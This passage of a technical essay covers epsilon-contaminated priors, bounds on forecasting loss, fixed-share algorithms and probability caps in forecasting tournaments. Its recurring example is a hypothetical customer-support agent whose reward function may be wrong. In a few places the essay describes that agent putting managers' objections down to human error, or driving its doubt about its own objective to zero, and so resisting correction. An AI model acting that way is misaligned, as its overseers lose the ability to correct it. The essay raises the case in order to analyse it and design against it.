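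Making the contaminant wider lets it cover more possibilities, but leaves less probability for any particular reading because the total must be 1. Once the contaminant is much wider than the reading, making it ten times wider has nearly the same effect as making ε ten times smaller. Either change means the agent needs about 3.3 more bits of evidence.

Al-Labadi and Evans found both problems in a similar calculation. They drew 20 observations from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, and used a base prior with mean 0.5 and variance 1. A contaminant with mean 3 and variance 1 made the data 261 times as probable as the base prior did. Moving the contaminant's mean to −3 cut this ratio to about 0.00000002. When they instead kept its mean at 0.5 and widened its variance, the ratio was 58 for a variance of 50 and 44 for a variance of 100.

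They also repeated the calculation with data that suited the base prior. No contaminant of any shape could then make the data more than 4.7 times as likely as the base prior did, so a 1% reserve could have reached a posterior weight of at most about 5%. A small reserve therefore does little harm to an agent whose base prior was reasonable, even if the developer chose the contaminant badly.

A very vague contaminant may have almost no effect even when ε is large. Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014), in *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, used data on 200 mice to estimate a safe limit for exposure to cumene, an industrial solvent that causes lung tumours in mice. In one test they mixed a prior based on expert opinion with a very vague one and raised ε from 0 to 1. The limit fell only slightly until ε reached about 0.8 and then dropped sharply, though the total change was only about 4%. The formula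 for w would explain the delay, since a contaminant that gives the data a low probability gets little weight until ε is close to 1. The total change was small because, with that many mice, the data mostly determined the limit under either prior.

A developer who is unsure where the truth might lie can also split the reserve among several contaminants. With ten equal shares, each contaminant starts 3.3 bits lower than it would with the whole reserve. Gupta, searching for recurring patterns in DNA, found that priors with several components made the score for whether a pattern was real less sensitive to further contamination.

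Spreading a contaminant's forecasts thinly weakens it, but dividing it among many hypotheses does not necessarily spread its forecasts. Suppose the support agent's 1% reserve is split equally among a thousand ways its reward function could be wrong, so that each starts at one in 100,000. If all of them predict that managers will object, the contaminant as a whole predicts objections just as well as a single hypothesis would. If η is again 1/10, each objection multiplies the contaminant's odds by ten, so two objections bring it to about even odds. The agent then has good reason to doubt its reward function, but it would need roughly ten more bits of evidence to work out which of the thousand faults the reward function has.

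### Considering every contaminant at once

A statistician who doesn't want to choose a contaminant can consider all of them. The result is a set of priors, and each prior in the set gives its own posterior. Huber worked out the lowest and highest posterior probability that any claim A can have over the whole set. Al-Labadi and Evans give a proof. The limits are

lowest = P / (1 + ε\* r(not A))

highest = (P + ε\* r(A)) / (1 + ε\* r(A))

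The symbols mean the following:

- P is the posterior probability of A under the base prior alone.
- ε\* is ε / (1 − ε), the starting odds on the contaminant.
- r(A) is the probability of the evidence under whichever hypothesis in A fits it best, divided by b, its probability under the base prior as a whole.
- r(not A) is the same ratio for the best-fitting hypothesis outside A.

Both limits follow from the weighted average. The posterior probability of A is highest when the contaminant puts all of its probability on the hypothesis in A that best fits the evidence. The contaminant's odds are then ε\* r(A), and its posterior for A is 1. Averaging this with P gives the upper limit. The posterior probability of A is lowest when the contaminant puts all of its probability on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A, which makes its posterior for A zero.

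After a reading of 1 in the instrument example, the probability that the quantity is greater than 5 is at most about six in a million, so no contaminant with a 1% share could make that claim plausible. After a reading of 6, the probability lies between 0.003% and 99.1%, depending on the contaminant. The mixed prior with a variance of 100 gives a single probability of 75%.

Statisticians often narrow the range by excluding contaminants they find unreasonable. Berger and Berliner considered contaminants with a single symmetric peak, and also those that leave the mixed prior with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger calculated ranges for single-peaked contaminants. Sivaganesan required the mixed prior to have a single peak, in the same place as the base prior's. He set ε at 10% and used a base prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and noise with variance 1. For each reading, he took the interval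 that would have 95% probability after the reading if the base prior were used alone. For a reading of 1, the interval's probability ranged only from 94.5% to 95.1%. For a reading of 3, it ranged from 86.1% to 96.3%.

These ranges are useful for checking a statistical conclusion. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A wide range is a warning not to rely on the answer. But an agent has to act, and to choose an action from a range of 0.003% to 99.1% it needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

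More evidence can narrow the range. If forty readings average 6, the lower limit on the probability of "greater than 5" rises above 99%. This works because the claim already had some probability under the base prior.

If the base prior ruled A out, P is zero. The lower limit also stays at zero whatever the evidence, because some contaminants rule A out too. Strong evidence can raise only the upper limit. I think the full set is therefore a poor way to help an agent recover from a prior of zero. A support agent that acted on the lower limit would never accept that its reward function was wrong. If it acted on the upper limit, it would take seriously any hypothesis that fitted the evidence well in hindsight, including absurd ones.

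Berger and Berliner also studied getting back to a single answer by using the prior in the set that makes the observed data most probable. In the instrument example, if the set includes every contaminant, this puts the whole 1% on exactly 6 after a reading of 6, and the estimate becomes 5.97. But because the statistician chooses the contaminant after seeing the reading, the contaminant fits even when the reading was a fluke. Restricting the set to smoother contaminants reduces this problem.

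Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning conflict to some degree in sets of priors more generally. In one example, they limit how much the probability of the data can vary within the set. A strict limit makes the conclusions robust but prevents learning. As they relax the limit, learning becomes possible, but the conclusions become brittle: slightly different priors can lead to very different posteriors.

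### Contaminated data

An agent that doubts its data can respond to a surprise in the opposite way from one that doubts its prior. Suppose the agent with the noisy instrument is sure of its base prior but thinks that one reading in a hundred is faulty, and that faulty readings have mean 0 and variance 101 whatever the true value is. A reading of 6 then has the same two densities as before, so the agent is 91% sure that the reading is faulty. A faulty reading carries no information about the quantity, so the agent's estimate is 9% of 3.0, or about 0.28. The agent with the mixed prior estimated 5.66 after the same reading.

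In a mixed prior, the 1% is the chance that the contaminant is a better guide to the quantity than the base prior, and every reading bears on that question, whereas in contaminated data it is the chance that each reading is faulty, independently of the others. Two faults in a row are unlikely, so a second reading of 6 raises the suspicious agent's estimate from 0.28 to about 3.3. If a single fault could affect both readings, the second would be much weaker evidence.

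The support agent faces the same choice when a manager objects. If its developers have made it robust to bad data but reserved no probability for its reward function being wrong, it will attribute every objection to human error, and that robustness will make it harder to correct.

Most recent work on ε-contamination in machine learning concerns contaminated data. In *Bayesian Robustness*, Bhatia, Ma and colleagues (2019) try to recover the posterior an agent would have reached from the good observations alone. They start with a standard algorithm that explores the posterior in small random steps, guided by the average gradient over all the observations, and replace that average with one that leaves out extreme values. Under their assumptions, the result is close to the posterior from the good data, with an error that grows with ε, which the user has to supply. They treat this as a separate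 problem from sensitivity to the prior.

In *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) infer ε from the data instead, without describing what the bad observations look like. They fit a model whose probabilities add up to 1 − ε rather than 1, so it leaves a share of the data unexplained, while an ordinary model has to account for all of it.

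The simplest version of the method raises the model's density at each observation to a fixed positive power and averages the results. If S is this average and C is the value it would have if every observation came from the model, the estimated share of bad observations is 1 − S/C. Bad observations far from anything the model predicts add almost nothing to S, so if they make up 10% of the data, S is about 90% of C and the estimate is about 10%. The full method produces a joint posterior for ε and the model's parameters, and flags the observations that fit the model worst.

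The estimated share of bad observations is too low when they look like good ones. If the average over the bad observations alone were half of C, a true share of 10% would be estimated as 5%. Fujisawa and colleagues give bounds on this error. An agent would therefore find it harder to allow for a person who makes plausible mistakes than for one who makes wild ones.

A single agent cannot use this method to set the reserve in its own prior. A dataset can contain thousands of good and bad observations, but the agent has only one reward function, from which it can learn little about how often reward functions are wrong. A developer who has built many similar agents could estimate that rate by counting the ones whose reward functions turned out to be wrong, although the count would miss unnoticed faults.

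## What reserved probability costs a predictor and how fast it pays back

An agent that reserves probability for an unlikely hypothesis forecasts slightly worse if its base prior is right and much better if that prior is wrong. Log loss measures both effects in bits, and two inequalities bound the losses whatever the agent observes. These bounds cover only forecasting, and an agent that acts can also lose through actions the reserved hypothesis leads it to take.

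### Two limits on the loss

An agent's total log loss over a run of observations is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole run, because that probability is the product of its forecasts for each observation in turn. As before, let b be the probability that the base prior as a whole gave to the run, and c the probability that the contaminant gave to it. The mixed prior gave the run a probability of (1 − ε)b + εc. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as either term alone. Taking minus the logarithm of each side gives

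loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the base prior + log₂(1/(1 − ε))

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the contaminant + log₂(1/ε)

With ε at 1%, the agent loses at most 0.0145 bits more than it would have with the base prior alone, and at most 6.64 bits more than if it had believed the contaminant from the start. These limits apply to the total loss over the whole run, however many observations it has.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation for any number of hypotheses and shows that a Bayesian mixture's total log loss is at most log(1/w) more than that of a hypothesis with prior weight w. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the mixture can never beat the best hypothesis, because the probability it assigns to the data is a weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses assign. Both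 bounds hold whatever process produces the observations.

Lindley's scientist, who was certain that a coin was fair and then saw a hundred zeros, lost 100 bits. The loss would have been 6.64 bits if the scientist had reserved 1% probability for the hypothesis "always zero".

Cutting the reserve ε from 1% to one in a million makes the first limit about ten thousand times smaller, but that limit was already tiny. The second limit only triples, to 19.9 bits.

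### The best size for a reserve

Suppose the real chance that the contaminant describes the process, and the base prior does not, is p. Over a long enough run the evidence separates the two, and the agent's extra loss approaches one limit or the other. Its expected extra loss is then

(1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) + p log₂(1/ε)

Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives (1 − p)/(1 − ε) = p/ε, so the expected loss is smallest when ε = p. So the best reserve for a forecaster is its real chance of being wrong. The next table gives the expected loss when that chance is 1%.

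| Reserve ε | Expected extra loss (bits) | Excess over the best reserve (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.199 | 0.119 |
| 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.184 | 0.103 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.919 |

If a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, an agent that reserves one in a million for it loses only about 0.12 bits more on average than an agent that reserves 1%. An agent that reserves 10% loses about as much. But among a hundred agents that reserve one in a million, 99 would lose almost nothing, and the one for which the hypothesis is true would lose an extra 13.3 bits.

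A developer rarely knows p. Because the expected loss is linear in p, the best reserve is then the average of the values the developer thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. A developer who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely should reserve about 5%, which is half the larger figure but fifty times the smaller. Developers who are uncertain about their own error rate therefore have a reason to reserve more than their typical guess.

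### How long recovery takes

Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair but has reserved some probability for the hypothesis that it lands heads 60% of the time, and the coin really does have that bias. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the reserved hypothesis, which gives 0.263 bits in its favour. A tail is 0.8 times as probable, which gives 0.322 bits against it. The average evidence per toss is

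0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = 0.029 bits

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true hypothesis from the false one. Dividing the evidence the agent needs by the evidence it gets per observation gives the approximate recovery time:

observations to even odds ≈ log₂(1/ε) ÷ average bits per observation

With a reserve of 1%, the agent needs 6.64 bits, or about 230 tosses. With a reserve of one in a million, it needs 19.9 bits, or about 690 tosses. The coin's bias affects the number of tosses much more than the size of the reserve does.

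| True share of heads | Average bits per toss | Tosses to even odds, ε = 1% | Tosses to even odds, ε = 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.00029 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 230 | 690 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 13 | 38 |
| 100% | 1 | 7 | 20 |

In each row, the reserved hypothesis has the coin's true bias. The recovery times are averages, and individual runs vary widely because each toss provides little evidence. For the 60% coin and a 1% reserve, the standard deviation is around 150 tosses.

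The second limit is 6.64 bits for all four coins, however slow the recovery, because a bias that takes 23,000 tosses to find hardly affects each forecast. An agent with no reserve loses an average of 0.029 bits on every toss of the 60% coin for as long as the tossing continues. The loss on one toss is twice the most that an agent with a 1% reserve could ever lose in total from holding that reserve if the coin were fair.

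### Splitting the reserve

Suppose a developer splits the 1% reserve equally among a million hypotheses, one of which is the 60% coin. Each starts with a probability of one in 100 million. The agent can still lose at most 0.0145 bits against the base prior, because that limit depends only on the total reserve. But its maximum loss against each reserved hypothesis rises by 19.9 bits, to 26.6. If none of the other hypotheses predicts anything like 60% heads, the agent now takes about 915 tosses, instead of 230, to reach even odds. Each doubling of the list adds one bit, or about 34 tosses.

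Dividing the reserve equally guarantees the smallest worst-case loss across the hypotheses on the list. However the developer divides it, at least one of the million hypotheses gets no more than a millionth of the reserve. If the first observation is something only that hypothesis allowed, the agent loses at least 26.6 bits at once. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) use this argument in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* to show that equal weights are the best choice for the worst case.

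The worst case is a poor guide when some hypotheses matter more than others. A developer can give a generous share of the reserve to an important hypothesis, such as "my reward function is wrong", while adding little to the evidence the others need. If that hypothesis gets a tenth of the reserve, it starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and the other 999,999 each need only 0.15 more bits of evidence than under an equal split.

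### How a reserve drains

The recovery times above assume that the coin was biased from the first toss. Suppose instead that it is fair for 1,000 tosses and then becomes biased. While it is fair, each toss gives an average of 0.0294 bits of evidence against the reserved hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses, the hypothesis's probability has fallen from 1% to about one in 70 billion, which is 36 bits short of even odds. Once the coin changes, the agent recovers 0.029 bits per toss, so it needs about 1,240 more tosses to return to even odds. Each fair toss adds about one toss to the delay, so after a million of them the agent would take about another million to notice a change.

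The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly. Its reserved hypothesis was that the coin had always been biased, and a thousand ordinary tosses are strong evidence against that. It had reserved no probability for a coin that starts fair and changes later. A plain reserve therefore protects an agent well against an error present from the start, but its protection against later changes weakens as evidence accumulates.

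The customer-support agent could have this problem if closed tickets measured its work fairly until the company began selling a more complicated product. Suppose managers object to nine in ten bad actions and, by mistake, to one in ten good ones. Each action that draws no objection then divides the odds that the reward function is wrong by nine. Ten such actions lower the log odds by almost 32 bits, and it takes ten objections to reverse the change. If the agent assumes that managers would certainly object if the reward function were wrong, a single action without an objection reduces the probability to exactly zero.

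Language models may become certain faster than Bayes' rule justifies. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models the results of up to 100 coin tosses and asked for the probability of heads on the next one. Larger models often gave answers too close to 0 or 1 when the correct Bayesian answer was far from both. The test measured forecasts of coin tosses, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would treat a hypothesis about itself.

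### Floors and fixed share

The simplest way to keep reserved probability from shrinking too far is to set a minimum for it. The CuSum test, which engineers have long used to monitor machinery, works this way. It keeps a running total of the bits of evidence that something has changed, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 10 bits, the test would detect the change in the coin after at most about 340 tosses on average, however long the coin had been fair. But it would also raise false alarms, at most once in about 1,000 tosses on average. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes that CuSum minimises the worst-case delay when the forecaster knows what the process will look like after the change.

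CuSum produces only an alarm, whereas an agent needs a probability for its next forecast. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, provided one with an algorithm called fixed share. After each observation, the agent does two things:

1. It updates every hypothesis by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes a fixed fraction α of each hypothesis's probability and divides it equally among the other hypotheses.

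If there are N hypotheses and one of them has probability w after the first step, the second step changes its probability to

(1 − α)w + α(1 − w)/(N − 1)

If the fair and biased coins are the only hypotheses and α is 0.1%, each one ends every round with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. The second step can also raise a hypothesis's probability from exactly zero, which Bayes' rule alone can't do.

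From a floor of 0.1%, the biased-coin hypothesis needs just under 10 bits of evidence to reach even odds, so recovery takes at most about 340 tosses on average. It is usually faster because the agent returns another 0.1% to the hypothesis after every toss, and these additions accumulate between unlucky runs. In exchange, the agent takes a small loss every round, which the first mixture limit bounds. If the coin stays fair, the agent loses at most log₂(1/0.999) bits per toss, or about 1.4 bits per 1,000 tosses. Raising α to 1% would cut the recovery time to 230 tosses but raise the loss to 14.5 bits per 1,000, half of what the agent would lose by treating a biased coin as fair.

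Fixed share follows from Bayes' rule if the agent believes that the right hypothesis has a chance α of changing after each round. Koolen and de Rooij describe it this way, as a prior over sequences of hypotheses. Adamskiy and colleagues found that two other natural designs lead to the same algorithm, provided α can vary over time. One adds a new copy of every hypothesis each round, with no past errors counted against it. The other restarts the learning process each round and averages over the restarts.

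The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of some standard of comparison. Here the standard is a forecaster that knew in advance which hypothesis to use at each moment. If that forecaster changes hypothesis k times in T rounds, the regret of fixed share under log loss is at most

log₂ N + k log₂(N − 1) + k log₂(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) log₂(1/(1 − α))

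The first term is the extra loss from not knowing which hypothesis is right at the start, assuming all begin with equal probability. The second comes from not knowing which hypothesis takes over at each change. The other two come from not knowing when the changes happen. Each change adds log₂(1/α), and each round without a change adds a little. Herbster and Warmuth state that, with the best choice of α, the total is of order k log N + k log(T/k).

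Suppose a coin is tossed 10,000 times in five blocks of 2,000, alternating between fair and biased, starting with fair. An agent certain that the coin is fair loses about 116 bits more than the forecaster that knew everything. Fixed share with α at 0.1% loses at most 55 bits more than that forecaster. A plain 1% reserve helps little, because it shrinks by 59 bits in each fair block and regains 58 in the biased block that follows. With average luck, the agent is still about 7 bits short of even odds when the coin turns fair again.

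Adamskiy and colleagues also calculated the exact worst case for any stretch of rounds, which occurs when the right hypothesis has fallen to probability zero just before the stretch begins. They proved that no algorithm can improve on fixed share's guarantees for every stretch at once if the designer can choose how α varies over time.

These guarantees depend on the loss function. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a regret bound of order k log(NT) for log loss and losses that behave like it, such as squared error on a bounded range. For other bounded losses, the bound is of order √(Tk log(NT)), which grows roughly with the square root of the run length even if the number of changes stays fixed.

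### Choosing how much to return

The best α is close to the real frequency of changes, just as the best ε is the real chance of being wrong. A bad guess for α does more harm, though, because it affects every round. In the five-block example, the best rate is four changes in 9,999 opportunities, or 0.04%. Using 0.1% instead adds 3.4 bits to the limit over 10,000 tosses, and would add about ten times as much over 100,000 tosses with the same frequency of changes.

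An agent can learn the rate as it goes. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* that this adds no more loss than learning the bias of a coin, though the memory required grows with the number of rounds. Koolen and de Rooij bound the extra loss of a similar method by 1 + ½ log₂ T bits over T tosses, or 7.6 bits for 10,000 tosses. That is more than the 3.4 bits that learning the rate would save here, so it is worthwhile only when the run is long or the guessed rate could be badly wrong.

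The agent can also return less and less probability over time. Adamskiy and colleagues consider a rate that equals 1/(2t) at round t when there are two hypotheses. Koolen and de Rooij propose one that falls slightly faster, so that the rates sum to a finite total. The agent then keeps some probability on the possibility that nothing will ever change again, and its total added loss stays bounded. The following table applies both schedules to the coin.

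| Method | Most it can lose if the coin stays fair for a million tosses (bits) | Tosses to notice a change after 1,000 fair tosses | Tosses to notice a change after a million fair tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain 1% reserve | 0.0145 | 1,240 | about a million |
| Fixed share, α = 0.1% | 1,443 | 340 | 340 |
| Fixed share, α = 1/(2t) | 9.8 | 380 | 720 |
| Fixed share, finite total | 1.4 | 570 | 980 |

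The figures for fixed share are upper limits on the average delay. For an agent that expects few changes, the last row looks best. It adds at most 1.4 bits of loss however long the coin stays fair, and after a million ordinary tosses the agent still detects a change within about a thousand more. A constant rate is better when changes are frequent, since each change late in the run adds 10 bits of loss instead of about 28.

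A developer may also not know how far back the agent's record remains relevant. A common approach is to give older losses less weight, but the right discount factor depends on how fast the world changes. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, prove that an algorithm with a good guarantee on every stretch of rounds also has one for every discount factor. This is because the discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets over all the stretches that end now.

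### Choosing where to return it

If a million other hypotheses split the returned 0.1% equally, each has a floor of one in a billion, and the 60% coin would again take about 1,030 tosses to recover. The split can also be unequal. In the version of fixed share that *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) uses, each hypothesis's floor is the share rate times its starting probability, so favouring a hypothesis in the original reserve also raises its floor.

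Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, trained a small neural network to set how much probability to return after each round and which hypotheses should get it. If the network gives a fraction q of the returned probability to the hypothesis that next predicts best, the change adds log(1/q) to the loss, compared with log K if the probability is divided equally among K hypotheses. The network could still give some hypothesis nothing, which would repeat the original mistake, so Hu mixes the network's allocation with a small equal share for every hypothesis. This is ε-contamination again.

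Hu tested the method on seven kinds of artificial data, with 32 forecasters to choose from, 600 rounds and a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. Most of the benefit came from returning any probability at all. Fixed share had 15% to 32% less regret than an algorithm that returned none. The trained network did best on all seven kinds of data, but had only 1% to 5% less regret than fixed share. On data with abrupt changes, the average regret was 25.7 for the algorithm that returned no probability, 19.6 for fixed share and 18.9 for the network. Fixed share's smallest gain came on data that mixed several kinds of change, where it cut the regret from 23.1 to 19.6.

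An agent can also need less evidence when the same few hypotheses keep returning. Suppose there are a million hypotheses, but the right one alternates between two of them, changing 20 times in 100,000 rounds. An agent that picks the new hypothesis from the full list needs about 20 bits at each change, or 400 in all. An agent that remembers which hypotheses did well before needs about 38 bits to identify the pair and then one bit per change, or 58 in all. Both agents also need about 250 bits to locate the changes. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) gives the general formula behind these rough figures and credits Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth with an efficient algorithm that nearly achieves it. That algorithm returns probability to hypotheses according to how much they had in the past.

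Many hypotheses vary continuously, such as the possible biases of a coin. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) extends fixed share to this case. After each of T rounds, the algorithm mixes a 1/T share of a fixed normal distribution into the current distribution. It can follow both gradual drift and sudden jumps, and the developer does not have to specify in advance how much drift to expect. Its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters d, while the best earlier bound for the same general class of losses grew as d to the power 10/3. With ten parameters, that factor falls from about 2,150 to 10.

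Remembering past winners is much harder in the continuous case. A predictor could treat each point on a fine grid of possible values as a hypothesis, but the number of points grows exponentially with d. Assos and colleagues show that, for an important class of losses, probably no fast algorithm can match the grid's regret, even when the right values alternate between only two points. Their proof assumes that no fast algorithm can detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two nodes. With 100 parameters and 50 changes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the slow grid method has a regret of about 250 and the best known fast method about 5,000. Under their assumption, no fast method can guarantee a regret much below 500.

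## How forecasters and trial statisticians reserve probability

Organisers of forecasting tournaments limit how close to zero a forecast can go, and clinical trial statisticians set aside part of the prior in case earlier trials are misleading. Both have to specify how much probability to reserve, because someone later checks the forecasts or acts on the trial results. The amounts range from about one in a million to one half.

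### What scores reward near zero

Log loss and the Brier score are the usual ways to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is de Finetti's squared penalty, averaged over questions. Both are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. But the two scores differ greatly in how much they reward honesty about unlikely events.

Suppose an event has a true probability p. A forecaster who says zero has an expected Brier penalty of p, and one who says p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so forecasting p instead of zero lowers the expected penalty by only p². That difference is 0.0001 for a 1% event and one in a trillion for a one-in-a-million event. Under log loss, a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty in both cases.

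A forecaster who rounded every 1% down to zero would worsen their Brier score by only 0.0001, much less than the real differences between forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives Brier scores from the benchmark ForecastBench as of October 2025. People with excellent forecasting records scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The penalty for rounding is one two-hundredth of that gap, so a tournament scored this way gives forecasters almost no reason to reserve probability for unlikely outcomes.

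### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that keeps forecasts away from zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If the customer-support agent has closed 100 tickets without a complaint, the rule puts the chance of a complaint about the next one at 1/102, or just under 1%, whereas the raw frequency would give zero. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the forecaster starts by spreading probability evenly over all possible success rates.

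On Lindley's run of a hundred zeros, a forecaster using Laplace's rule has a total log loss of log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, almost the same as with a 1% reserve for "always zero". But after the run, a scientist with that reserve is nearly certain that the zeros will continue, while Laplace's rule gives only a 101/201 chance that the next hundred symbols will all be zeros. After a million zeros, it gives a chance of about one half that the next million will be zeros. The rule gives every outcome some probability, but its even spread over success rates gives each exact rate a probability of zero, so the forecaster can never come to believe in a law without exceptions.

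Applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that anyone who understood the causes of sunrise should be far more confident, because the rule uses only the count of past sunrises.

With m possible outcomes, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + m), and the imaginary observations can outweigh the real ones. If tickets fall into a thousand categories and the first hundred are all about refunds, the rule gives only a 9% chance that the next one is about a refund.

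### Caps and minimum densities

Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. For numerical questions, it adds a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every forecast's probability density, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This is in effect ε-contamination with ε at about 1% and a flat contaminant. A forecaster whose own forecast gave no probability to the region containing the answer therefore scores at most about 6.64 bits worse than someone who submitted a flat forecast.

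Even within these limits, extreme forecasts lose many points when they are wrong. On yes-or-no questions, one of the platform's scores gives 0 to a forecast of 50%, 100 to a perfect forecast, and −897 to the worst possible forecast. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 1.3 points if the forecaster is right and subtracts 332 if not, so it improves the expected score only for forecasters who are wrong less than about once in 255 such forecasts.

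Limits elsewhere are often much lower because they are meant to keep the arithmetic working. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) clips probabilities to between one in a million and 999,999 in a million before converting them to log-odds, since the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. A wrong forecast at that limit would add 19.9 bits of log loss, about as much as answering 50% on twenty questions.

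FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started in 2013, set a minimum on the scores rather than on the forecast probabilities. For the seasons from 2014/15 to 2019/20, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) evaluates forecasts by the exponential of the log score. The exponential of a team's average log score over a season is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened, so a single zero would make the whole mean zero. The challenge therefore counted any natural-log score below −10 as −10, the score for a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With that limit, a team that gave the outcome 50% in 99 forecasts and zero in one would still have a mean of 46%.

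A truncated score is not quite proper, because the penalty for a zero is finite. A team that cares only about its expected score should therefore give zero to any outcome it considers less likely than about 1 in 8,100 and move that probability to other outcomes. Capping the forecast doesn't create this incentive, because the team can't submit a zero.

For the seasons since 2021/22, in which the forecasts are of hospital admissions, the evaluation uses the Weighted Interval Score. This score penalises wide forecast intervals, and it penalises outcomes outside an interval in proportion to their distance from it. The penalty is always finite, so the score needs no cutoff.

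A cap protects a forecaster's score but doesn't help the forecaster learn. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a coin always lands heads, and it lands tails a hundred times. If a platform raises each forecast of tails from zero to 0.1%, the forecaster loses about 10 bits on every toss, or nearly 1,000 in all. A forecaster who had reserved 0.1% of the prior for "always tails" would lose about 10 bits on the first toss and none after that. The cap would not help Lindley's scientist, whose forecast of one half never comes near it. If a developer only capped the support agent's stated probabilities, the agent would report a 0.1% chance that its reward function is wrong after the first objection and still report 0.1% after the hundredth.

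### Pushing averages towards 0 and 1

Caps keep forecasts away from 0 and 1, but averages of several people's forecasts often become more accurate when moved closer to 0 or 1. Statisticians call this extremizing, and the usual method is to multiply the log-odds by a number greater than 1. In 2014, Ville Satopää, Jonathan Baron and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and found that it beat several standard ways of combining forecasts.

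The same year, Baron and another group of colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. The first is that random errors pull the average towards the middle, because a person who ought to say 99% can err far downwards but hardly at all upwards. The second is that each person knows only part of what the group knows.

For example, three forecasters start at even odds on an event, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Each forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds by 64 and forecast 98.5%, so the right correction is to triple the log-odds of the average. If the three had instead read the same newspaper article, 80% would already be right and any extremizing would make it worse.

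A mistaken correction does the most damage to forecasts near 0% or 100%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, a factor some researchers use for language models, turns a forecast of 1% into about 0.035%. If the event then happens, the log loss is 11.5 bits instead of 6.6.

A forecast can need both extremizing, which makes up for evidence that forecasters have not pooled, and a reserve of probability for mistakes that they share. Ten forecasters with separate evidence, each at 80%, together support odds of about a million to one. If there is also a 1% chance that they have all misunderstood the question, in which case the answer is a toss-up, the forecast should be 99.5%. The reserve has to come after extremizing, which would otherwise shrink it.

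### Language models as forecasters

Recent tests do not show that language models' forecasts are generally too timid or generally too extreme. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) started from earlier evidence that the models hedge towards 50%, and tried the √3 correction on averaged forecasts. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and the squared error on this measure rose by 61%.

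Corrections fitted to past results have worked better. A common one, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit questions whose answers are known. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.104 to 0.034. The human baseline's Brier score was still far better, at 0.061.

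Correcting forecasts that were too close to 50% can't account for all of that improvement. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, and moving forecasts further from 50% doesn't change which side they are on. Some of the gain must have come from the constant that Platt scaling adds, which suggests that the model favoured one answer too much overall.

The direction of the error can also depend on the subject. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found its model overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A single multiplier for all questions would make the forecasts for one group worse, so the method fits a separate adjustment for each source.

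Most of these results are Brier scores, which barely register mistakes near zero. Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots are more informative about the extremes because their scores are based on log loss. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of 39 bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament. Of the prize winners, 38% capped their bots' forecasts. Among them, capping had a 0.48 correlation with score, and 47% of the top fifteen did it, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

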